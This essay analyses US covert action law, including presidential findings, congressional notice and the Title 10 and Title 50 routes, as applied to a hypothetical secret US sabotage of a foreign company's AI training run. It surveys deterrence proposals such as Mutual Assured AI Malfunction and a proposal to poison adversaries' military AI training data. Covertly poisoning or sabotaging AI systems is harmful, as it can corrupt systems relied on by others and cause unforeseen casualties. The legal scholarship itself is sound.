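# Covert action law and the sabotage of foreign AI projects: who must approve, who must be told, and whether that is accountability

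## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects and the law on secret operations

AI sabotage means deliberately disabling, damaging or slowing another country's artificial intelligence project by hacking, through insiders or by physical attack. Since 2025 several strategists have argued that governments should threaten it, prepare for it or at least expect it, because the first state to build an AI far more capable than people might dominate the others or endanger them all. In the United States, secret sabotage would normally count as covert action, the legal term for government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Covert action requires a finding, the president's written determination that the operation is necessary and important to national security. The president must also report the operation to Congress, but can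 sometimes limit the report to eight members.

In a hypothetical case, intelligence officials tell a president that a foreign company's training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, is weeks from producing a dangerous capability. The president wants it stopped. A lawyer could list who else must sign off or be briefed, but those steps would be hard to carry out well because there is very little time and the whole decision rests on a technical forecast that few people in government can check.

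*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise by RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Participants had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, within 12 months. Then a leading US company said that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support. Participants who believed that AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, and Predd and colleagues noted that carrying these out would mean "short-circuiting" the government's traditional processes. The options included speeding up American work as well as countering China's, and an exercise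 is weak evidence of what a real president would do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made the best-known case for sabotaging rival AI projects in a March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a race for AI dominance endangers every state, including those not taking part. A country that rushes ahead may lose control of its AI, which would harm everyone's security, or it may keep control, in which case its rivals' survival would depend on what it chose to do. Rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds in either case, so they don't need to know which outcome to expect.

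Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expected rivals to threaten sabotage and the threat to deter, because a government that foresees its project being wrecked has little reason to bid for dominance. They named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed itself. The two differ in a way that matters for law, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to sabotage a project that may not yet have harmed anyone, because of what the project might become.

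The proposed means escalate from espionage to physical attack. Espionage tells a government what its rival is building and how far along it is. Covert sabotage makes the project stall or fall short without revealing who is responsible. Next come overt cyberattacks, whose effects the victim can see, and then physical strikes on the data centres that house the chips. US law treats these means differently. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that spying falls under an exemption for intelligence collection and needs no presidential finding. Covert sabotage is the most likely of these means to fall under the covert action rules. An open cyberattack or an air strike is more likely to be a military operation, which the armed forces report to different committees and at a different time, so a president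 who escalates may come under different overseers.

Readers have taken MAIM as both a prediction and advice. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two. The prediction is that the United States will not develop artificial superintelligence on its own, because other states would threaten or carry out sabotage. The advice is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should try to bring this about. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defended both, but one can accept the prediction and reject the advice. The paper's example has the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, although the same logic applies to any pair of rivals. US covert action law doesn't apply to that example,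 because it constrains the United States only when it is the attacker.

Formal modelling gives the prediction some support. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race as a game between the United States and China. If the two play only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, meaning that each side's own interest leads it to sabotage the other. When Root added risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or the spread of the technology, cooperation became possible under some conditions. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so the one-shot result is best read as a limiting case. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described an arrangement closely resembling MAIM, which they called Threat of Sabotage, and rated its risk of war as high. They also doubted its stability, because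 AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not so secure that rival governments couldn't monitor and disrupt them.

### Other proposals, and the public record

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should use covert action to corrupt the data used to train adversaries' military AI systems. The essay appeared in the Lieber Institute's forum on the law of war at West Point. Covert action requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress, which Conti said would provide "both strategic alignment and democratic accountability". Intelligence agencies would lead, and the Defense Department would supply expertise and infrastructure. Conti cited the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for this division of labour.

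Conti also borrowed principles from the law of armed conflict, while acknowledging that they do not bind in peacetime. Under the proposal, planners should aim at systems for reconnaissance, targeting or command, and avoid those that support civilian infrastructure. The invented case falls outside the proposal because its target is a private company whose model could have civilian as well as military uses. Conti assumed that a finding and a notice to Congress produce accountability, but that is in doubt.

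Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered more aggressive measures. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and now helps to lead CNAS's work on Indo-Pacific security. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes recommended that American policymakers rehearse in a simulation the decision to halt a Chinese AGI effort, including when and how to do it, and prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted a passage saying that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Stokes thought that such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The report also raised the possibility of military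 strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive ones. At an online event a week after its publication, Stokes urged the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thought that striking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

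These are plans for a contingency that might not arise. According to Stokes's CNAS report, AGI is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community and might never be, and whichever country built it could still fail to turn it into wealth, power and influence. If that is right, the emergency in the invented case is less urgent, because finishing second would be a setback and perhaps a recoverable one. Participants in the RAND exercise disagreed about much the same point.

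As of early December 2026, the public record contains no confirmed case of a state sabotaging another country's AI project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that leading American laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and judged that all of them are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Even if that judgement is correct, penetration is not the same as an attack. The nearest public event came in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those were open strikes on commercial infrastructure, not covert sabotage of a training run. The lack of confirmed cases proves little either way, because well-hidden sabotage would look from outside like a run that failed by itself, and companies have few reasons to publicise their failures.

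### What Congress did between 1974 and 1991

Congress began writing the rules that would govern the invented case about fifty years ago, and it wrote them piecemeal. DeVine reports that some observers have described Congress's approach to intelligence before 1974 as "benign neglect". When President Eisenhower authorised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to orchestrate the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, no congressional committee was specifically responsible for overseeing such operations, and no statute required the president to tell anyone in Congress about them.

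That changed after revelations about the CIA's secret programmes in Southeast Asia and its surveillance of the antiwar movement at home. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed on 30 December 1974, barred the CIA from spending public funds on a covert action until the president had found the operation important to national security. It also required that Congress receive a description of the operation's nature and scope. The president was now personally tied to each operation, because an aide or agency head could no longer make the decision alone.

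In 1975 two temporary committees investigated the intelligence agencies, one in the Senate under Frank Church and one in the House under Otis Pike. They made the first formal attempt to find out how much the agencies had been doing. They became the model for two permanent committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (created in 1976) and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (created in 1977). These are the intelligence committees that receive findings today.

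President Carter did not tell Congress in advance about the April 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran because he feared a leak. After this lapse, a law of October 1980 gave the executive a general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, including about significant planned operations. It cut the number of committees entitled to covert action reports from as many as eight to two. It also let a president, in extraordinary circumstances, limit advance notice to the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees, a group now known as the Gang of Eight.

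The 1991 law followed the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration hid from Congress that it had diverted money from arms sales to Iran to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress required findings to be in writing, barred findings that approve an operation after the fact, extended the requirement from the CIA to every agency, and defined covert action in statute for the first time. That framework, with later amendments, is still in force. Congress learned of the lapses behind these laws because operations failed or came to light, so it is harder to know how presidents handled operations that succeeded and stayed secret.

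### Covert and clandestine, Title 50 and Title 10

American practice distinguishes clandestine operations, in which the government hides the operation itself, from covert ones, in which it hides the sponsor but the effects may be plain to everybody. Copying the foreign company's plans without the company noticing would be clandestine, while wrecking its training run would be covert if the company knew that somebody had done it but could not say who. An operation can be both. The distinction matters because clandestine activities, as DeVine pointed out, do not need a finding, although other duties to notify Congress may apply.

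Title 50 of the United States Code contains much of the law on intelligence agencies, and Title 10 contains much of the law on the armed forces. Officials use the numbers as shorthand for two routes of approval and oversight. On the Title 50 route, the president makes a finding, and the intelligence committees generally hear of the operation before it begins. On the Title 10 route, the Defense Department generally informs the Armed Services committees (which, together with the Appropriations committees, make up the defense committees) once an operation has started, often as part of a briefing on a larger campaign. If the target were a training run only weeks from completion, the operation could easily be over before the committees heard of it.

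The two routes share people and institutions. The secretary of defense has authority under both titles, many intelligence agencies sit inside the Defense Department, and a few members of Congress serve on both an intelligence committee and a defense committee. Some lawyers therefore see the titles as "mutually supporting". The overlap complicates oversight because similar operations can be reported to different committees at different times. The covert action statute exempts "traditional military activities" but does not define the term. DeVine observed that the Defense Department treats some operations resembling covert action as traditional military activities, or as "operational preparation of the environment", meaning groundwork for possible later fighting.

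Conti's essay shows how the labels mix. Conti argues for Title 50 authority, including a finding, but justifies corrupting an adversary's data partly on the grounds that it prepares the environment for future operations, which is military doctrine. A planner could keep the doctrine, drop the finding, and present much the same operation as a military matter.

### Four questions of accountability

A signed finding and a log of briefings are evidence that officials followed the required steps. Whether anyone is answerable for the operation depends on four other questions.

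- Who decided? Without an identifiable decision-maker, blame drifts down to the people who carried out what they took to be orders.
- Who outside the executive knew beforehand? Someone who hears of an operation only afterwards can criticise it, but cannot test the intelligence behind it or point out a risk that the planners missed.
- Could they stop it? Members of Congress who hear of a plan but have no means to block it, delay it or cut off its money are witnesses, and a president can later cite their silence as consent.
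- Who must answer afterwards? If the secrecy that protected the operation also hides a mistaken forecast or a broken rule, the next president has less reason to take care.

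## Deciding whether an operation counts as covert action

The president in the invented case needs a finding only if stopping the training run would be covert action. The 1991 definition is now in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. It covers any activity of the United States government "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Congress exempted traditional counterintelligence and activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. It also exempted traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities, along with routine support for them and for other agencies' open work abroad. Smaller exemptions cover administration and the security of the government's own programmes.

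Two reports from 1991 help interpret these general words. In June, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) explained the definition phrase by phrase. In July, negotiators from both chambers settled the final text and explained it in a conference report, which the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) has put online. Both reports are evidence of what Congress meant, but neither is law, and the final text differs in places from the version the Senate committee explained.

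The committee and the negotiators both wrote that they were clarifying existing practice, without widening or narrowing it. The committee listed activities that everyone already understood to be covert action, including paramilitary operations, propaganda and support for candidates in foreign elections. The list did not include damaging a company's computers. Even so, Chesney (2013), a law professor at the University of Texas, thought it easy to see how hacking to commit sabotage would fit the definition at first sight. In *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law*, he wrote that the difficulty lay in the exceptions.

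### Slowing a private company's AI work

Any agency's activity can count as an activity of the US government, and the Senate committee included White House staff. If an American AI laboratory attacked a Chinese competitor entirely on its own initiative, the attack would fall outside the definition, though it might also break other laws. When several agencies take part in an operation, the conferees wanted lawyers to judge each agency's part separately. An open military operation might therefore not be covert action even if the CIA's deniable help with it was.

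The target's status as a private firm matters most to the definition's phrase about conditions abroad. A lawyer who wanted to avoid a finding would have only a weak argument that one firm's training schedule is not a political, economic or military "condition". Nothing in the definition requires the target to be a government, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the core of the definition read broadly. The committee left out a phrase from an earlier executive order about supporting national foreign policy objectives so that lawyers would examine the activity itself and not argue over which policy it served. The president's reason for acting also weakens the argument, because officials who believe a model is dangerous enough to justify wrecking a foreign company's work can hardly claim that doing so would leave economic and military conditions abroad unchanged. The argument might be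 stronger if the operation only briefly delayed a minor firm's product.

The government must also act in order to influence those conditions. If an American spying tool crashed the training run by accident, that would be a failed collection operation, which the agencies would have to report to the intelligence committees if the failure was significant. The conditions must be abroad, but the machines can apparently be in the United States. If the company rented computing power from a data centre in Virginia, an attack on those machines could still be meant to influence conditions in the company's home country, though it would also raise questions of domestic law.

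The Senate committee regarded the hidden role of the United States as the essential element of covert action. When it acts, the government must want to be able to deny its part to the outside world, though not to its overseers in Congress. An operation prepared in secret is not covert action if the government intends to acknowledge it once it takes place, even if it lies about the operation's aims. Because the test is what the government intended, an attack that its planners expected to deny is still covert action if investigators trace it to the United States.

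This test is hard to apply to some plans. If a president privately told Beijing that the United States was responsible but denied it in public, the operation would probably still be covert action, because Congress wrote of public acknowledgement. Officials might also record an intention to acknowledge the attack afterwards, then keep postponing the acknowledgement. Neither of the 1991 reports sets a deadline, and outsiders would have trouble proving that the original intention was false.

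### Spying that turns into sabotage

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Stealing them is intelligence collection if analysts want to find out what the model can do. But the same break-in could be a step towards changing economic conditions abroad if officials plan to give the weights to an American company so that it can catch up, or to publish them so that the foreign company loses its lead. The exemption for intelligence collection is then much harder to claim.

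The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 exempted only operations that the CIA intended solely for gathering intelligence. By 1991 the Senate committee had concluded that neither the CIA nor Congress applied the test that strictly in practice, and it replaced sole purpose with "primary purpose". It also said that it did not want agencies to design operations around the covert action rules. Chesney described the newer test as a search for an operation's centre of gravity, and pointed out that the answer can change over time. Software inside a foreign network may be able to both copy data and disrupt machines, and its primary purpose may seem to be collection until somebody uses it for disruption. The statute does not specify when to judge an operation's purpose, or whether lawyers must reassess it as the operation continues.

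*A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2024) describes how one operator with one foothold in a network can spy, prepare an attack and carry it out within minutes or even seconds. Watford, a US Army lawyer, thought the old categories no longer matched how such operations work. In the invented case, American agencies may well know about the training run because they are already inside the company's network, and disrupting the run might then require no new break-in.

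The most defensible reading is that disruption is a separate activity with its own purpose, and that the president must approve it before it begins. Otherwise an agency could classify any access it gained as intelligence collection and later use it for sabotage, the kind of evasion the Senate committee wanted to prevent. Spying before that approval would not itself break the rule, because the committee accepted that agencies could plan an operation and gather intelligence on its feasibility before the president signed anything.

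Congress may still have to be told about an operation that is classed as collection rather than covert action. The Congressional Research Service noted that presidents must notify Congress of the intelligence agencies' significant clandestine activities as well as of covert actions. The Senate committee interpreted this duty to include planned activities with major foreign policy implications, and stealing a leading Chinese model would surely have those. The classification matters more inside the executive branch, because without a finding it could be much harder to establish who had decided on the operation if it went wrong.

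### Counterintelligence against companies that copy US models

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Johnson (2026), in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, reported that the companies had sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and ChatGPT and used the answers to train their own, a technique called distillation. The agencies said China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

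Suppose the company in the invented case had done this, and officials wanted to describe wrecking its training run as counterintelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee understood traditional counterintelligence as protection against espionage, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons. Its examples included running double agents and exposing a hostile service's spies. Because the committee included organisations and persons, it might not matter that Beijing did not direct the company. It is less clear that questioning a commercial AI service millions of times is espionage, even when the company disguises its accounts. As Johnson noted, AI developers also distil one another's models for legitimate work.

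Officials would have a better case for treating some responses as counterintelligence than others. Feeding misleading answers to suspect accounts resembles the long-standing practice of influencing what a foreign intelligence service collects. Destroying a model that the company trained on copied answers does little to protect those answers, because they have already left the country. The conferees also set a limit. Activities that aim to bring about major changes in a foreign power's defence policy, or to provoke a significant military response, are covert action even if they use counterintelligence methods. An attempt to end a rival's project that the president regards as decisive would be close to that limit and possibly past it.

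### Court-approved seizures

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized three internet domains from QTFY, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers working out of a private company in Nanjing. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reported that the seizures cut off access to the group's two main platforms, which hackers had used against targets including NASA and the Federal Reserve. A court had authorised the seizures. The operation was exempt as law enforcement, and even without that exemption it would not have been covert action, because the government acknowledged it.

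A president could not count on court-authorised seizure to stop a training run. Uren (2026) explains in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the hackers' systems were vulnerable to it because they relied on domains written into their code. A training run inside a foreign data centre need not depend on anything an American court can reach. If the company rented servers in the United States, agents with a warrant could seize them, but they would need evidence of a crime, and being weeks from a dangerous capability is not obviously a crime.

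An operation would not fall within the exemption just because the FBI carried it out. The Senate committee concluded that a law enforcement agency would not be engaged in traditional law enforcement if it secretly disrupted a criminal enterprise in another country, without that country's consent and by means the law does not authorize. FBI agents who hacked the company's machines overseas and hid their involvement would therefore need a finding, much as CIA officers would.

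### Diplomacy, routine support and help from allies

American diplomats could ask the government that hosts the company's data centre to inspect it or cut off its electricity. Carrying messages and negotiating are traditional diplomacy, even through private intermediaries. The Senate committee rejected some officials' description of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran as traditional diplomacy, because diplomacy does not ordinarily involve such financial transactions. Secretly paying a foreign official to cut the power would not be traditional diplomacy either, for a similar reason.

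Routine support means equally modest help from an intelligence agency, such as transmitting diplomats' messages, providing a safe house for a meeting or lending equipment. The committee warned that such support must not become a "backdoor" to covert action.

Asking an ally to carry out the sabotage is a harder case to classify. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that counted any American request to a foreign government or private citizen to conduct a covert action as covert action itself. President George H. W. Bush (1990) refused to sign it, arguing that nobody could tell which conversations counted as requests and that diplomats would become afraid to hold sensitive talks. He added that intelligence agencies would still not ask others to do what an executive order forbade them to do themselves. The Senate committee then proposed to cover third parties acting on the government's behalf and under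 its control, including those to which it gave significant money or equipment. Congress left both provisions out of the final definition.

The U.S. Code requires agencies to report covert actions that others carry out "for or on behalf of" them, and a finding must indicate whether the president expects outsiders to play a significant part. If the United States only asks another party to act, the request may fall outside the definition of covert action. Practical help is an American activity in its own right, so lawyers could judge it separately, as the conferees wanted. If the National Security Agency secretly gave an ally the access it needed to ruin the training run, that help would seem to meet every element of the definition. The case for a finding would be much weaker if the ally acted for its own reasons and used only information that the United States shared routinely.

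### Six versions of the invented case

The table applies these rules to six ways of stopping or copying the company's model. It gives only the likely category for each, because small changes in the facts could move several of them to a different category.

| Version | Likely category | What makes it doubtful | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The CIA disrupts the training run in secret | Covert action | Little, unless officials treat it as a continuation of earlier spying | The president, who must sign the finding |
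| B. Cyber Command, the armed forces' hacking organisation, disrupts it in secret | Traditional military activity, under a 2018 law on secret military cyber operations | Whether the operation meets that law's conditions, and whether the CIA gives deniable help | The president or defense secretary, when authorising the operation |
| C. The United States disrupts it with a cyberattack that it acknowledges | Open military operation | Officials might keep postponing the acknowledgement | The president, by choosing to admit responsibility |
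| D. The armed forces strike the data centre with a missile | Open military operation | The government might intend to deny the strike | The president, by choosing to admit responsibility |
| E. An intelligence agency steals the model and does nothing else | Intelligence collection | Officials might plan to publish the model or give it to a competitor | The agency and its lawyers, unless they refer the matter upwards |
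| F. An ally or private firm disrupts the run with US help | Covert action, if the help is secret and substantial | A bare request or routine sharing of intelligence may not count | The president, advised by the agencies that would help |

Oddly, a missile strike that Washington planned to deny would probably need a finding, but a cyberattack that it planned to deny might not, because of the 2018 law (versions B and D). The strike would probably need one because in 1991 the Senate committee did not regard an operation by disguised military forces as a traditional military activity if the government did not intend to acknowledge it.

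### When the executive labels its own operations

Versions A and B could involve the same software and do the same damage to the same company. They differ mainly in which organisation the president puts in charge, and therefore in who oversees the operation.

Officials had a choice of procedure for Stuxnet, the sabotage software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Chesney cited the journalist David Sanger's account, in which Defense Secretary Robert Gates insisted on moving the operation from military command to the intelligence agencies. President Obama then had to review and renew a set of findings. In Chesney's analysis, an operation like Stuxnet could also have qualified as a traditional military activity if military personnel had commanded and carried it out. The executive moved towards the stricter procedure in this case, so officials do not always use their discretion to escape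 oversight.

Presidents have defended it openly. When Bush (1991) signed the revised bill, he called the new definition of covert action "unnecessary". He wrote that he would continue to bear in mind the historic missions of the armed forces when deciding which military activities were covert actions.

DeVine wrote that offensive cyber operations may count as covert action only if a presidential finding accompanies them and they proceed under the covert action statute. Officials may sort operations this way in practice, but the test is circular, because under the statute an operation's nature determines whether it needs a finding. If the finding made an operation covert action, a president could avoid the rules by not signing one.

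The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that officials decided case by case, without clear principles, whether an operation was an intelligence activity. It raised similar concerns in 2016. In a 2021 article on congressional oversight of modern warfare, Hathaway et al. found that some operations could fall under several committees or under none. A congressional staff member told them that the line between Title 50 and Title 10 operations was still unclear.

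Wall (2012) argues in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* that the line is clearer than this. Wall considers any operation that the defense secretary orders and the military commands to be a military operation, and sees no legal or historical basis for members of Congress to reclassify its preparations as intelligence activities. This rule is easy to apply, but the president and the defense secretary choose the chain of command, so they would still choose who oversees them.

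The law puts some limits on how officials label an operation. Officials who mislabel a covert action, and so proceed without a finding, risk spending money on it unlawfully. Under the conferees' rule that each agency is judged separately, the CIA's deniable contribution to a military operation may need its own finding. Since 2010 the statute has also expressly entitled the intelligence committees to ask for the legal basis of a covert action. These limits work better if somebody in Congress already suspects that the label is wrong, and the statute gives the committees no vote on the label.

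Other pressures can favour either label. Chesney observed that preparing a finding usually brings in several departments, some with reasons to oppose the plan or change it. A careful president may value their involvement, while one with only weeks to act may see it as a reason to send the operation through the military. Congress's control of funding can reinforce the executive's choice. A former congressional staff member told Hathaway et al. that the Defense Department preferred to talk to the committees that controlled its budget and conducted its oversight, and the department sometimes resisted other committees' requests for briefings.

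One remedy would be to presume that the covert action statute governs cyberattacks unless Congress has separately authorised force against the target. *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* (Brecher 2012) proposed that the president establish this presumption by executive order. Under such an order, the starting assumption for both versions A and B would be that the president must sign a finding. A later president could revoke the order, however, and in 2018 Congress took the opposite approach by classing secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities.

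## Writing and approving the presidential finding

In version A of the invented case, the CIA secretly disrupts the foreign company's training run, so the president must issue a finding before the agency acts. Section 3093 of Title 50 sets out what a finding must contain but not how a proposal should reach the president. Executive orders and custom govern that process, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from former officials.

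### From proposal to signature

*An Overt Turn on Covert Action* (Radsan, 2009) describes the usual route for a proposal. Radsan, who had been a CIA lawyer from 2002 to 2004, relied on a book by William Daugherty, who had handled the agency's dealings with the National Security Council (NSC), where the president's senior advisers coordinate foreign policy. A planning group under the head or deputy head of the CIA's operations directorate considers the proposal first. If the group approves, the proposal goes to a review group under the agency's executive director, then to the CIA director or deputy director, and then to a working group from several departments. At the NSC, a committee of deputies discusses and revises the plan. A committee of principals, including the relevant cabinet secretaries, then decides whether to recommend it to the president. The committees may have changed since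 Radsan wrote.

In the invented case, these six stages would have to fit into a few weeks, and officials at each stage would know that the president already wanted the run stopped. Under President Obama, officials discussed some proposals for months or years, according to Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020). A president can shorten the review or skip the review committees, because the covert action statute does not mention them. Radsan wanted presidents to state publicly when the CIA director may bypass these committees and go straight to the president.

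A shorter review gives officials less opportunity to object. Treasury officials long opposed operations to wipe or leak foreign bank data, partly because other states might retaliate against American banks. An official might similarly warn that American data centres would be the next targets. No step in the approval process guarantees that someone who understands AI training will test the forecast on which the operation depends.

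Lawyers take part throughout. Caroline Krass, in a written answer to the Senate in 2013 before she became the CIA's general counsel, said that the general counsel and senior lawyers from other departments make sure a proposal does not violate domestic law and identify any potential violations of international law. Opinio Juris' *Contra CIA, Non-Self-Executing Treaties Are Still the Supreme Law of the Land* (2015) reproduces her answer.

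The attorney general's role is less certain. President Carter's executive order named the attorney general among the officials who had to consider covert actions, but President Reagan's 1981 order dropped the list. Radsan thought the attorney general should review legality because that office is more independent of the intelligence agencies than lawyers at the CIA and the NSC are. That independence matters more if the CIA's own lawyers are close to its management. *Friday Round Up! 10/17/25* (Rangappa, 2025) recounted that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, also became its general counsel in autumn 2025. Under the process Radsan described, someone with both jobs could approve a proposal as a manager and also advise on whether it was lawful.

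### The conditions for a valid finding

The president must determine that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In version A, the objective might be to keep a particular company from completing a model that could help attackers disable power grids. "Keeping America ahead in AI" would be a much weaker objective, because almost any attack on a foreign laboratory would serve it. The U.S. Code does not require the finding to explain why diplomacy or export controls would fail, or how confident analysts are in their forecast, so a finding based on a bad forecast could meet every formal condition.

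Radsan argued that Congress nevertheless expects some detail. A finding should explain why the foreign country matters, what type of covert action the president is approving, and how it relates to the rest of American policy towards that country. Radsan wrote that this would take more than a line but could fit on a page.

The finding must also be in writing. Before the 1970s, presidents often gave their approval by hints so that they could later deny it. For example, the CIA believed it had authority to kill Fidel Castro, although it seems neither President Kennedy nor his brother Robert put anything in writing. The only exception today is when the United States must act immediately and there is no time to write a finding. Officials must then make a written record of the president's decision at the time and turn it into a finding within 48 hours. A deadline several weeks away would not normally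 qualify, but the exception might apply if the CIA learned overnight that the company would finish the next morning.

Outside that emergency rule, a finding cannot approve any part of an operation that has already taken place. President Reagan's finding of 1985 tried to do this. If CIA hackers began interfering with the training run on Monday and the president made the decision on Thursday, Monday's interference would remain unauthorised.

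The finding must name every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it. If the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied access to the company's network, the finding would have to name both the NSA and the CIA. Staff from outside the CIA must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules.

The finding must also disclose any expected use of third parties not subject to US government rules, such as an allied intelligence service, but the statute does not explicitly require it to name them. An engineer inside the foreign company would be harder to classify, because someone the CIA had formally engaged might count as its contract agent rather than a third party.

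Finally, a finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute. A separate clause forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media, which could limit the cover story. The CIA could not plant a report that the run had failed because of bad engineering in order to calm American voters or investors. If it wanted only to mislead the foreign company, and American newspapers happened to repeat the story, the clause would less clearly apply, because it depends on intention.

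### Paying for the operation and preparing for exposure

Congress reinforced these conditions by restricting spending. Under section 3094(c), no agency may spend money on a covert action, or direct anyone to spend it, until the president has signed the finding or issued it under the emergency rule. The restriction covers any funds available to the agency, not just those Congress has appropriated, so an agency could not avoid it by using a gift from an ally. Officials who release the money therefore have their own reason to ask whether a finding exists.

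The CIA also needs a lawful source of funds. Congress would be unlikely to pass a new appropriation in a few weeks, and asking for one openly could expose the plan. The agency can instead draw on its Reserve for Contingencies, money set aside for unforeseen needs, once its director has notified the appropriate congressional committees. After notifying Congress, it can also move money from a lower-priority activity if the new one meets an emergent need or is more effective or efficient. Neither route requires a committee vote. But the CIA cannot use its funds for an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied them, so a denial already in law would bind the president.

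Since 2014 the president has also had to prepare a written plan for responding if a covert action becomes public without authorisation. The duty applies to each type of activity, so one general plan for exposed cyber sabotage might satisfy it. Version A needs a more specific plan, for which officials would have to decide what to tell the host government, how to warn American AI companies of retaliation, and whether to admit responsibility. Conti warned in the Lieber Institute essay on corrupting military training data that if a sabotaged system later killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States. The plan might therefore have to cover accidents months after the operation ended.

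### Narrow and broad findings

The statute does not specify how much a single finding may cover. The president could authorise the CIA to disrupt one company's training run at one data centre during the next six weeks, or to disrupt any foreign AI project that the CIA judges to have passed a certain capability threshold, with no end date.

Under the narrow finding, the president chooses the target, and the authority expires. If the company moved the run to another site, the CIA would have to return for a revised finding, perhaps with only days left. The broad finding avoids this delay by letting the CIA decide which projects are dangerous enough to attack. Analysts would have to interpret the threshold, so a disputed technical judgement could start an act of sabotage the president had never considered.

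Stansfield Turner, CIA director under President Carter, thought the agency considered narrow findings a nuisance and Congress distrusted broad ones because they were easy to abuse. Carter's early findings were short and general, and he added detail after members of Congress complained. By 2009 Radsan suspected that these preferences might have reversed. CIA officers who feared prosecution could want precise written permission, while cautious members of Congress might prefer vague findings that made it easier to deny responsibility if something went wrong.

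The programme against al-Qaeda after September 2001 shows how much a president can delegate. Radsan cited a report that a ten-page memorandum had expanded a counterterrorism finding that Reagan signed in 1986. The details remain secret, but Radsan inferred that President George W. Bush had approved a list of important targets, or criteria for choosing them, and that the CIA had then revised the list and decided when to strike. Radsan accepted that presidents must delegate some decisions, but thought that a single sentence ordering comprehensive covert action against al-Qaeda would not satisfy the 1991 law. By the same reasoning, a sentence ordering the CIA to stop dangerous foreign AI would not be specific enough.

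A president could combine the two approaches in one finding that approves preparations against several projects but requires the president to approve each attack separately. This would save the CIA time on planning.

### When a later step needs fresh notice

Even when a finding is broad, the president must ensure that Congress receives written notice of any significant change to the approved covert action and of any "significant undertaking" under the finding. Since 2010 the statute has listed six factors that the president must consider when deciding whether an activity is a significant undertaking.

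| Factor | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|
| Significant risk of loss of life | Cutting off a data centre's electricity when a hospital shares the supply |
| Expansion of existing authorities, including for research, development or operations | Destroying the company's finished models as well as delaying the new one |
| Significant spending or use of other resources | Extending a six-week operation to two years |
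| Need for a funding notice under section 3094 | Drawing on the CIA's contingency reserve |
| Significant risk of revealing intelligence sources or methods | Acting on information that only one employee could have provided |
| Foreseeable risk of serious damage to US diplomatic relations if the activity leaks | Attacking a second company, based in a friendly country |

The factors guide the president's judgement, and none automatically requires notice. But it would be hard to argue that sabotaging a leading foreign AI company carried no serious diplomatic risk, so each new target under a broad finding would probably call for its own notice.

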